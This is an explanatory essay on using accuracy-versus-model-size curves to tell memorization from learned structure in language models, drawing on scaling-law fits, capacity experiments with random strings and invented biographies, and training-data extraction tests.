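# Using performance trends across model sizes to tell memorization from learned structure

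## The inference from accuracy and model size, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. With enough training, these probabilities become good enough for the program to answer questions. Developers often release the same design in several sizes. When accuracy on a test rises with model size, researchers sometimes treat the rise as a clue to whether the models are recalling particular things from their training text or have learned a rule that works on cases the text never contained.

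The distinction matters in practice when a developer deletes a document from the training data. A model trained without that document cannot recall anything from it, but can still learn a rule that many other documents reflect.

### Parameters, loss and size curves

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside it. A model's size is its number of parameters, N, which ranges from under a million in laboratory experiments to more than a trillion in the largest public releases. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The loss on each token of training text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, based on the tokens before it. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 1/2, and 4.6 for 1/100. The training loss is the average over all tokens in the training text.

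A size curve plots accuracy on one test against parameter count for a series of models. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives a typical example for recalled facts. In its test, models finish sentences such as "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion in the Pythia series, and from 28% at 0.6 billion to 64% at 14 billion in the Qwen3-Base series.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives an older curve of accuracy against model size. It tested models of several sizes on three-digit addition, with a few solved examples in the prompt. The full model, with 175 billion parameters, got 80.2% right, while the next largest, with 13 billion, got less than 10%.

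Both curves go up, and hardly anyone would explain them in the same way.

### Memorization and learned structure

Memorization here means information that a model holds about particular training items, beyond what the general pattern of the data would give it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, turn this into a quantity. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for the general pattern, and ask how many bits the trained model saves in describing an item x:

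memorization of x = log₂ max{p(x), p_ref(x)} − log₂ p_ref(x)

Here p(x) is the probability the trained model gives the item and p_ref(x) is the probability under the reference.

Take a person's birth year. Suppose the general pattern leaves 64 years equally likely, which is 6 bits of uncertainty, and the trained model gives the right year a probability of one half, which leaves 1 bit. The model has memorized 5 bits about that person. Now take an example from Morris and colleagues, a training item that states the value of 2^100. The answer is 31 digits long and sits in the training text word for word, yet a reference model that can do arithmetic already predicts it, so the memorized amount is close to zero. Under this definition, a model can reproduce a training item exactly without having memorized it. (The measure is only as good as the reference. For ordinary text Morris and colleagues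 use a larger model whose training data include everything the smaller one trained on, and it may have memorized some of the same items, in which case the measure comes out too low.)

Birth years are a good example because almost nothing else predicts them. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary because no rule determines whether they are true, so a model can only guess a fact that was not in its training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it guessed three different dates, all wrong.

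Learned structure is a regularity in the data that lets a model answer cases it was never trained on. Kalai and Vempala's contrasting category is the systematic fact, such as 572 < 120523, which a model can get right by learning the rule behind it. Three-digit addition belongs in this category because one short procedure covers all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers.

Addition has a rule, but this doesn't show that GPT-3 used it. The evidence that it did doesn't depend on model size. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems in their test, in two written forms, and found 17. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake made when adding numbers rather than looking up the answer. The search could have missed sums in tables or other notations, but it would have had to miss nearly all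 of them for memorization to explain the results.

A controlled experiment can separate the two cases more cleanly. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) describes a tiny model, with 701,000 parameters, that was trained on three quarters of the 16,384 possible sums in a small binary addition task and tested on the rest. A control run kept the same inputs but replaced every answer with random digits. Because no rule connected the inputs to these answers, the model could get the training items right only by memorizing them, and it could only guess on the held-out quarter.

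Most real test questions draw on both general knowledge and stored facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a test of obscure facts, gives the example of a university's founding year. General knowledge narrows the year to an era of roughly 500 years, and the model must have stored the further 9 bits or so needed to pick out the exact year. How much each part matters depends on the marking. If the test demands the exact year, knowing the era hardly helps. If it offers four choices spread over eight centuries, a model with a fair idea of how old universities in that country tend to be could do well without remembering anything about the university.

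Accuracy on arithmetic can also partly reflect memorization. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) cites earlier findings that models do better on sums whose numbers appear often in the training text. It therefore tests models on two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, where a remembered base-10 answer will often be wrong.

### Three versions of the inference

Researchers draw three conclusions from size trends, and they need separate treatment:

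- (a) Accuracy rises with model size, so the models have learned structure.
- (b) Accuracy depends strongly on model size, so the models are storing facts.
- (c) Accuracy rises from one model generation to the next at a fixed size, so the models have learned structure.

Versions (a) and (b) are opposite interpretations of the same curve, and each has some intuition behind it. The intuition for (a) is that difficult abilities seem to appear only in large models, and that memorized snippets alone wouldn't produce them. The intuition for (b) is that memorization requires storage capacity, which parameters provide. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) observes that the usual claim about scale, that larger models do predictably better, doesn't explain how they improve. It describes the default assumption as larger models simply "know more", and argues instead that scale reorganizes how models represent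 reasoning. Its evidence is the geometry of those internal representations, which is a different kind of evidence from an accuracy curve.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, plotted Pythia models' performance on translation, trivia, exam questions and school mathematics against how often related phrases occurred in the training data. Performance rose with frequency, and rose more in larger models. They remark that this seems to show larger models memorizing more, but that better generalization would explain the same curves. They then measured memorization separately.

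The argument for (b) is sound in one direction. Li points out that a model storing F facts needs at least as many parameters as F divided by the number of bits each parameter can hold (Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 for GPT-style models), so accuracy on a test of underivable facts should depend on model size. But Li first chose questions whose answers couldn't be derived. A strong size dependence on some other test doesn't show that its answers are stored facts, because rules could produce size dependence too.

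The two curves above count against the backward version. Fact recall in the Pythia series gained 40 points over a 75-fold increase in parameters, or about 21 points per tenfold increase. GPT-3's three-digit addition gained at least 70 points over a 13-fold increase, or more than 60 points per tenfold increase. The comparison is rough because the model series and prompts differ, but if steepness indicated stored facts, addition would look far more like stored facts than recall of capital cities does.

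Version (c) tries to avoid the problem by comparing models of the same size. If the number of parameters determines how many facts a model can store, two models of equal size have equal capacity, so the newer one must owe its advantage to something other than storage. De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning in *AssayBench*, a benchmark of gene-screen predictions, and Li's claim that facts do not compress would supply the premise. But models with equal capacity can still store different facts. The older model may have had unused capacity, and the newer one has usually trained on more text and more recent text, which may include the answers.

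### The scaling law

The formula that researchers most often use to relate size to performance is a scaling law, an equation fitted to the results of many training runs. In the version that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training over 400 models, it reads:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final training loss, N the parameter count, and D the number of tokens of training text. L₀ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having finitely many parameters. It shrinks as N grows, at a rate that α determines. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps, and it shrinks as D grows.

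The original constants were slightly off, because the fitting software stopped too early and the paper rounded the results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and fitted them again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.357, a data penalty of 0.356 and a total loss of 2.53. With 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the penalties fall to 0.160 and 0.153, and the loss to 2.13.

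None of these numbers measures what kind of thing a model learned. L is the average loss over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is somebody's birth year and another one in a thousand is the answer to a sum. L falls by 0.002 whether a model lowers its loss by 2 units on each birth year or on each answer, even though the two improvements come from learning quite different things.

One can push the formula further and still not get an answer. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, point out that letting D go to infinity removes only the data penalty. With the constants above, a 1-billion-parameter model with unlimited text would end at 2.17, still worse than the 2.13 that the 10-billion-parameter model reaches with 200 billion tokens. So there should be something in the data that the larger model learns and the smaller one never does. It could be a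 stock of rare facts. It could equally be rules, and Huang and colleagues in fact find larger models picking up rare and complex learnable tasks. (They treat the argument as suggestive only, since the power law need not hold that far out. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) likewise notes that the formula has no term for the interaction of N and D and fits poorly at extreme values of either.)

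Accuracy can jump as model size increases even when loss falls gradually, if the test marks only whole answers right or wrong. For example, a model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right independently with probability 0.46 gets about 10% of answers right, while one with probability 0.93 per digit gets about 80%. A sudden rise in accuracy at some model size is therefore poor evidence that models first learn a rule at that size.

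### Size and data rise together

The most serious problem with reading size curves is that other things often change along with size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that, to get the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget, parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. The ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues confirms. A model with 1 billion parameters therefore needs about 20 billion tokens, one with 10 billion needs about 205 billion, and one with 67 billion needs about 1.5 trillion.

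In a series built to that recipe, the larger models have more capacity and were also trained on more text. In the worked example, the loss fell by 0.40 between the two models, and about half of that drop came from the data term. An observer who plotted loss against parameter count would attribute the whole drop to size.

The same thing happens to single facts. A fact that occurs once in every 10 billion tokens appears about twice in the 1-billion-parameter model's training and about twenty times in the 10-billion-parameter model's. Each such appearance of an item is called an exposure. Recall of the fact would very likely improve along the series even if the extra parameters contributed nothing. Accuracy on a rule would improve in the same way, since the larger model also trains on ten times as many examples of it.

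More careful curve-fitting cannot undo this. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, work out why. If every model in a series has k tokens per parameter, then D = kN, and the law becomes

L = L₀ + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

The two exponents are usually close (0.348 and 0.366 in the refit). If they were equal and every run had the same ratio k of tokens to parameters, the two penalties would merge into a single term, (A + B/k^α)/N^α. The measured losses would then determine only the sum in the brackets, and infinitely many splits between size and data would fit equally well. When the exponents are nearly equal, the split exists in principle, but the estimate is extremely unstable. Varying the ratio solves this problem. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, so it makes sense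 to split their losses. Kricheli and colleagues checked 24 published designs and found that 13 had too narrow a range of ratios to pass their test.

Hoffmann and colleagues also compare a large model with a smaller one trained on more text. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that the models had to answer without looking anything up, Chinchilla scored 31.5% and Gopher 24.5%, with five solved examples in the prompt. On TriviaQA, Chinchilla scored 73.2% and Gopher 63.6%. The models also differed in a few other training details, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that four times as much text gives test material more chances to leak in. Either way, the result counts against version (c), because accuracy on factual questions went up while the room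 to store facts went down.

Some series avoid the confound by training every size on the same text, as Pythia does with a corpus called the Pile. This makes exposures equal, but a rising curve still isn't evidence of structure, since in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) accuracy depended on parameter count even for sequences that a model could only memorize. Other series don't necessarily use 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers deliberately go far past it to get small models that are cheap to run. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Pooling several developers' models on one plot adds the differences between their training recipes.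 In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of factual recall, Llama models were consistently above the common trend and Gemma and Qwen models below it. Interpreting a size curve therefore requires knowing what text each model was trained on and how much of it.

### How much a rising curve is worth

Even a clean curve may be weak evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by dividing the probability of an observation under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. Multiplying the odds held before the observation by this ratio gives the updated odds.

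Suppose we initially think a series of models is equally likely to owe its gains on a test mainly to learned structure or mainly to memorization. We then observe that accuracy rises with model size. If a rising curve has probability 0.9 when the gains come mainly from structure and 0.8 when they come mainly from memorization, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The observation therefore raises the odds of structure from 1:1 to 1.125:1, and its probability from 50% to about 53%.

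The 0.9 and the 0.8 are invented, but the second figure can't be very low, because curves for plainly memorized material, such as capital cities, also rise. Version (a) correctly treats a rising curve as what structure predicts, but it leaves out how often curves would rise without structure. Version (b) makes the same mistake in the opposite direction.

OpenAI's researchers, by comparison, searched GPT-3's training data for their addition problems and found fewer than 1% of them. That result would have been surprising if GPT-3 had been reciting sums. If we assign it a probability of 0.05 in that case, to allow for sums in notations the search didn't cover, and 0.9 if the model was adding, the likelihood ratio is 18. Starting from even odds, the probability that the model was adding rises to about 95%.

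It would take 19 independent rising curves to move from even odds to a 90% probability if each curve multiplied the odds by 1.125. Nineteen tests on a single series of models would fall well short of 90%, because they would all involve the same models and training text.

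## Random strings and invented facts

According to version (a), a rise in accuracy with model size shows that the models have learned structure. Experimenters can test this by training models on data with no structure and checking whether accuracy still rises with size. Random strings are the simplest data of this kind. If an experimenter picks every token independently and at random, no string helps to predict another, so a model can continue a string correctly only by luck or by having memorized it in training.

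Larger models still get more right.

### How much a parameter can store

Morris and colleagues measure memorization by how many fewer bits it takes to encode an item with the trained model than with a reference model. A model that gives an item probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. For random strings, the reference model can be exact, because the general pattern is that every token is equally likely.

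In their main experiment, each string had 64 tokens and each token had 2,048 possible values, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. Encoding a string takes all 704 bits with a model that has memorized nothing about it. If the model instead gives each correct token a probability of one half, encoding takes only 64 bits, so the model has memorized 640 bits.

They trained GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of many sizes, for a million steps each. Large enough models memorized the small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount each model memorized leveled off. That plateau is the model's capacity, and it grew almost exactly in proportion to parameter count, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing parameters in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

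The total that a model memorizes should then be the smaller of its capacity and the information in the dataset. Morris and colleagues checked this with a model of roughly 670,000 parameters and 4,096 strings, whose length they varied. At 4 tokens per string, the data held 180,000 bits and the model memorized 173,000. At 32 tokens, it memorized nearly all of the 1.44 million bits. At 64 tokens, the data held 2.88 million bits, which exceeded the model's capacity, and it memorized 2.29 million. The prediction was off by 1.7% on average.

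Dividing by the information in the dataset gives a size curve:

fraction memorized = min(1, cN/H)

Here c is the capacity in bits per parameter, N the parameter count and H the information in the dataset, in bits. The curve doesn't depend on learned structure, and it rises in a straight line until the model can store all H bits, then stays flat.

On real text, a model can also learn general patterns. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token passages from the web, after removing duplicates. As they enlarged the dataset, memorization rose until the model's capacity was full and then fell, because the model replaced details of particular passages with patterns that helped on many. Loss on unseen passages began to improve only once the training data exceeded the model's capacity. One theory they mention is that a model without room to store passages one by one has to share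 information between them. A model trained on a very small dataset could finish every training passage from its first 32 tokens, while one trained on a very large dataset finished training passages about as often as unseen ones, so general patterns probably accounted for the remaining successes.

None of this supports version (a). Capacity grows with parameter count, so a larger model can memorize more individual passages, and it takes more text to fill that capacity. Morris and colleagues found that larger models memorized more of a given set of passages.

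### Larger models also memorize faster

A large model can often reproduce something after only a few exposures. Researchers had observed this with ordinary text, and an obvious explanation is that a larger model has learned more about the language, so less of each sentence is new to it. If that were the whole explanation, quick learning would be a sign of learned structure.

In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, published in November 2026, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy tested this on 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits. They ranked the sequences and drew them for training with Zipfian frequency, so the sequence of rank k comes up in proportion to 1/k. Words in natural text follow a similar distribution. The most common sequence made up about 8% of the draws and the thousandth about 0.008%. The deeper models trained for 200,000 steps with 256 sequences per step,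 so the most common sequence appeared roughly 4 million times and the rarest roughly 40 times.

They counted a sequence as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. Models memorized the sequences roughly in order of frequency, and the number they got through was proportional to parameter count. Models with 12 layers held about one sequence per 100 parameters and models with one layer about one per 200, which is 1 and 0.5 bits per parameter. So a 12-layer model with a million parameters would hold about the 10,000 most common sequences, and one with 2 million parameters about 20,000. (Their largest models failed to converge at the learning rate that all models shared, and the capacity estimates leave those out.)

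The larger models also needed fewer exposures to memorize a sequence of a given rank. The sequences contained no language, so better knowledge of language could not explain the difference.

A clue came from within single models. Rare sequences, which a model memorizes late in training, needed fewer exposures than common ones. The number of exposures fell with rank as k^(−α), where α was about 0.7 for the 12-layer models and 0.85 for the one-layer models. At 0.7, a sequence that is ten times rarer needs only a fifth as many exposures. We can work out from this how quickly the models were speeding up. Let r(t) be the rate at which the model stores bits at step t, and R(t) the sum of r up to that step. A sequence that comes up with probability p_k has been memorized when p_k·R(t) reaches its 100 bits. Since p_k is proportional to 1/k, R has to grow in proportion to k by the time the model memorizes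 sequence k. That time is the number of exposures divided by p_k, so it grows as k^(1−α). Putting the two together,

R(t) ∝ t^(1/(1−α)), and so r(t) ∝ t^(α/(1−α))

The exponent of r was about 2.3 for the 12-layer models and 5.7 for the one-layer models. It was nearly the same at every model size, but larger models kept accelerating for longer.

In the data-switch experiment, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with a new random set after 40,000 steps and continued training. Accuracy immediately dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after one exposure.

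The drop to chance matters as much as the fast recovery. If the models had learned structure, they would have predicted at least some bits of the new sequences better than chance. They couldn't, because the bits were random. All that carried over was skill at memorizing, which the paper calls meta-memorization.

They also located this skill inside the network. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, combines attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens, with feedforward blocks, which turn that information into a prediction. After a model switched from training on old sequences to new ones, it had forgotten the old ones by the end of training. When the experimenters restored the feedforward blocks from before the switch and kept the newer attention heads, the model again recalled the old sequences at above-chance accuracy. This suggests that the feedforward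 blocks hold the memorized sequences, while the attention heads do something that works for any sequence. Each head had settled on reading particular positions, and together the heads supplied enough information for a simple classifier to distinguish new sequences using only their output. A larger model can pass more of this information to its feedforward blocks. Models trained with their attention weights fixed at zero failed to learn the sequences.

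There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the speed, which is that larger models have more free space. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on random labels and found that the time to memorize them depended almost entirely on f, the share of the model's capacity that the labels would fill:

passes through the data ≈ 12.07 · e^(11.1f)

A dataset that fills half of a model's capacity takes about 3,100 passes to memorize. In a model twice as large, the same dataset fills a quarter of the capacity and takes about 190. The difference in capacity used can explain why one model memorizes faster than another, but not why the same model memorizes a second, equally large set of sequences faster than the first, so Nguyen and colleagues' mechanism is also needed.

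Song and Ye then gave their models a task that does have a rule, division modulo a prime number (clock arithmetic, with a prime number of hours on the clock). They trained the models on half of all possible problems and tested them on the other half. Small models that could learn the task at all got the test problems right as soon as they got the training problems right, even when they had enough capacity to memorize every training answer. Larger models memorized the training half first and solved the test half only later, a delay that researchers call grokking. As parameter count grew, the time needed to memorize fell more steeply than the time needed to find the rule, so beyond some size, models memorized before they found the rule. At the largest primes they tried, however, no model size showed the delay consistently.

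### Invented facts

Invented facts are closer than random bits to real test questions, and the experimenter still controls what there is to learn.

In the best-known experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated up to 20 million fictional people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These details come to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. The wording of each biography changed between exposures, so a model could not rely on reciting a fixed text. After some further training, the models could answer questions about the people.

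With 1,000 exposures per fact, models from 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter at their peak, and none stored more than 2.3. The ratio hardly depended on the depth or width of the network. Models recalled nearly everything as long as the dataset required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the experiment with up to 500,000 people and models of 1 to 40 million parameters, and again found about 2 bits per parameter. Some of these models were looped, meaning they ran the same layers four times in a row, which adds computation without adding parameters. Looping left the storage unchanged, but on the longest nested arithmetic problems, a three-layer model got 11% right without looping and 92% when looped four times. The reasoning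 behind version (c) works for this fixed-size comparison because the parameter count and the source of training problems were the same, and the separate storage experiment had shown that looping adds no storage.

Two models of the same size usually differ in more than that, and Allen-Zhu and Li's other experiments show how much the other differences can matter. When biographies made up only an eighth of the training tokens and the rest was filler, the models' capacity for the biographies at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Even at 1,000 exposures, capacity was 1.3 times lower than at 100 exposures without the filler. Starting every biography with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. Two models of equal size could therefore differ greatly in their recall of the same facts because of the surrounding text and its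 labels, and an observer using version (c) would attribute the difference to learned structure.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but its total parameter count is the better guide to how much factual information it can store. In the same study, a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model with the same total. Rounding parameters to 8 bits after training had almost no effect on capacity, while rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

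Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, did similar work at about the same time, but with real facts. Most came from a table of 10 million companies, with entries such as founding date, legal representative and longitude. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still reproduce about 95% of them exactly. Capacity grew linearly with parameter count, and a line fitted to models of up to 38 million parameters correctly predicted the result for one of 308 million. Both figures exclude the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The models memorized almost nothing with fewer than about 35 passes through the data, and more passes helped up to about 1,000.

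Because the companies were real, some of the answers were partly predictable. Lu and colleagues tested the models on companies left out of training, and the models answered some questions correctly for most kinds of fact. A company's name may contain the name of a region, from which a model can estimate the company's longitude. An investment company usually has far more registered capital than a fruit shop. The models also did best on unseen companies for the kinds of fact they memorized most easily. A size curve for real facts can therefore reflect both memorized answers and educated guesses.

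Models also memorized answers that they could have worked out. In one test, a model learned the longitudes of companies and the differences in longitude between pairs of companies. The differences follow from the longitudes by subtraction, so they should have needed little extra storage. But the model did about as badly as when the differences came from an unrelated set of companies. Facts stated in both directions (from company to representative and from representative to company) also took up space twice.

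### Why the capacity estimates differ

These experiments put the capacity of a parameter anywhere from 0.5 to 3.6 bits, a wider range than we would expect if capacity were fixed. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) explains a good part of the spread. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could memorize a set of random facts without error. Each fact linked a subject and a relation to an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France", with the objects picked at random. For each dataset, they searched over many training settings and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact.

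The main result of *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) seems to contradict all the others. The paper proves that, for random facts and a one-layer model, it is enough for the network's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) to grow with the logarithm of the number of facts. If width grows this slowly, the parameters in the attention and feedforward layers hardly grow at all as the number of facts increases.

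Basareh and colleagues gave every subject and object its own token, so the embedding table grew as they added facts. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts and about 700,000 bits of information. The smallest model that memorized it had a width of 19, with 4,617 parameters in its layers and about 316,000 in its embedding table. It stored 152 bits per parameter if only the layers are counted, but 2.18 if the embedding table is included. Across their six largest datasets, the full count gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to what Allen-Zhu and Li had found with a very different method.

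| Experiment | Training data | What counted as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random 64-token strings | Every bit saved, including partial knowledge of a string | About 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Names and personal details, but not wording | 2 at 1,000 exposures, 1 at 100 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random linked facts | The whole dataset, with no errors allowed | 2.0 to 2.2 for the larger datasets |
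| Song and Ye | Random labels | Every bit saved on the label | About 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random 100-bit sequences, some much rarer than others | 100 bits for each sequence at least 90% correct | 0.5 to 1 |

Other differences matter too. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences, and the bits it uses for them don't count toward its score. Nguyen and colleagues' rarest sequences had only a few dozen exposures, too few to fill a model's capacity according to Allen-Zhu and Li's results. Nguyen and colleagues' threshold can also overcount or undercount what a model has stored. If the model gets 10% of a sequence's bits wrong, it may have stored as little as 53 bits of information about the sequence, but the sequence counts for 100. A sequence below the threshold counts for nothing, even if the model has partly learned it.

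Capacity measurements are also hard to extrapolate to real knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that 7 billion parameters, which would hold 14 billion bits, would be enough for everything in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Lu and colleagues estimated that memorizing Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts, would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Even at one bit per fact, Wikidata alone would exceed the 14 billion bits that the 7-billion-parameter model could hold. The figure of 2 bits per parameter is best treated as a measure of capacity for well-rehearsed facts in a laboratory, and capacity is probably lower for facts that a model has seen only a few times.

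### What storage alone does to an accuracy curve

Suppose a test covers 10 million independent facts of 20 bits each. Every question has about a million equally likely answers, so guessing is hopeless, and the facts add up to 200 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, models of three sizes would do as follows:

| Parameters | Bits stored | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 50 million | 25% |
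| 50 million | 100 million | 50% |
| 100 million | 200 million | 100% |

Accuracy rises smoothly from 25% to 100%, and the models have nothing to learn except the facts. The rise would be steeper if larger models also had more exposures to each fact, as they would in a series with a constant ratio of tokens to parameters. With 100 exposures for the smallest model and 1,000 for the largest, accuracy would rise from 12.5% to 100%.

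The example assumes that a model stores a fact either completely or not at all. This is roughly what happened when some sequences were more common than others, since the models memorized the common ones first. Real facts also differ greatly in frequency, which changes the shape of their curve. But Morris and colleagues found that a model with more data than it can hold spreads its capacity evenly over the items. The smallest model in the example would then store only 5 of each fact's 20 bits, and would have about 1 chance in 33,000 of answering correctly. The middle model would have about 1 chance in 1,000. Accuracy would be nearly zero for both and 100% for the largest, even though the stored information grew linearly with model size.

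Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) observed a jump of this kind, though from a different cause, in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on the mixture. Models recalled almost none of the biographies until they reached a certain size, beyond which recall rose quickly past 60%. This threshold size was larger when biographies made up a smaller share of the mixture.

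Their explanation is that training puts capacity wherever it reduces the loss most. A small model gains more from learning the common patterns of web text than from storing somebody's birthplace, so it uses all its capacity on those patterns. A larger model gains less from putting further capacity into web text, and at some size storing biographies starts to reduce the loss more. More training barely helped the small models. A 70-million-parameter model trained on a mixture that was one-fifth biographies still recalled almost nothing from them after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

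Gu and colleagues then ran the experiment with a rule in place of facts. They gave the models worked examples of calculating the slope of a line through two random points, a task with 99 million possible questions. Accuracy on fresh questions jumped at a certain model size, much as it had with facts. Since a jump appeared in these experiments both when the models had to store facts and when they had to learn a procedure, it couldn't be used to distinguish the two, although people sometimes take a sudden jump as a sign of understanding. Jumps can also occur in very small models. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a model with 1,930 parameters learned 8.2% of a list of capital cities, and one with 6,220 parameters learned all of them.

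### The reply that real data are never random

A defender of version (a) can accept all of this but reply that it has little to do with real language models, because real data are full of structure. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* itself lists some of the structure that random facts lack, such as correlated relations and attributes that take only certain kinds of value.

The reply is right about text in general. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model that trained on 15 trillion tokens could store about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text takes up about 7,000 gigabytes on disk. Even allowing for compression, the model can't have memorized more than a small part of that text. Its ability to predict ordinary text must come mostly from general patterns, and so must much of larger models' advantage on such text.

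However, a test covers particular items rather than a sample of ordinary text, and those items may be exactly the ones that a model can't work out from general patterns. Morris and colleagues found that the web passages an overfull model had memorized most were those with the rarest words, mainly passages in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew in a largely English dataset. A model's score on one test can come from memorization even if the model has learned a great deal of structure from its training data.

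The experiments with random data show that memorization alone can produce a rising size curve, whether smooth or sudden, and can make larger models learn faster. They don't show whether memorization produced the curve for any particular real test, or how much of the curve it explains. But they do improve the earlier estimate of the likelihood ratio, which assumed a probability of 0.8 that accuracy rises with size if the gains come mainly from memorization. That probability should be nearer 0.95 when a test covers more information than the smaller models can hold and the models have seen that information enough times. If the probability for structure stays at 0.9, the ratio drops to 0.95, and a rising curve moves a 50% probability of learned structure only to about 49%.

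Basareh and colleagues' experiments suggest that a better test is to compare models trained on a dataset with models trained on a random dataset of the same size. Besides purely random facts, they used datasets with a regularity built in. In one, every relation held in both directions, like "is a sibling of". In another, one relation followed from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". For datasets of 360 facts or more, the models that memorized these were consistently narrower than the models that memorized the same number of random facts. Width increased with the number of facts for every kind of dataset, so the structure was visible only in comparison with the random facts.

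Even this gap depended on good training. When the experimenters tuned only the learning rate and batch size, which they describe as the usual practice in earlier work, the structured and random datasets needed networks of the same width. The size trend therefore no longer distinguished structured data from random data.

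## Training passages and test answers seen before

Real text, unlike random strings, has patterns, so a model that has learned enough about English or code can sometimes predict a passage it never saw. Larger models predict better and store more, so they may complete more of their training passages for either reason.

### The prefix-and-continuation test

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) set out the usual test in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave the model a passage from its training data without the last 50 tokens and had it continue the passage by choosing the most probable token at each step. The passage counted as extractable if the model produced the missing tokens exactly. Fifty tokens is about 25 words, longer than a typical English sentence.

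"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" tested four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. The share of training passages that could be extracted rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of model size, by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* tested whether larger GPT-Neo models completed more passages from their training data, the Pile, only because they were better at predicting text. It gave the same passages to GPT-2 models of similar sizes, which were trained on a different collection of web text. If better prediction were the only cause, larger GPT-2 models should also have completed more passages, but they showed no similar growth. The GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of about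 the same size completed 6%, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. Training on the Pile therefore accounts for roughly 34 of the 40 percentage points.

The control's 6% could be too high or too low an estimate of pure prediction. GPT-2's training text also came from the internet and may have included some of the passages, which would make the estimate too high. But the Pile contains a lot of source code, and a model trained on other code would probably have predicted the code passages better than GPT-2 did, so the estimate may be too low. A better control would be a model trained on the same corpus with only the tested passages removed.

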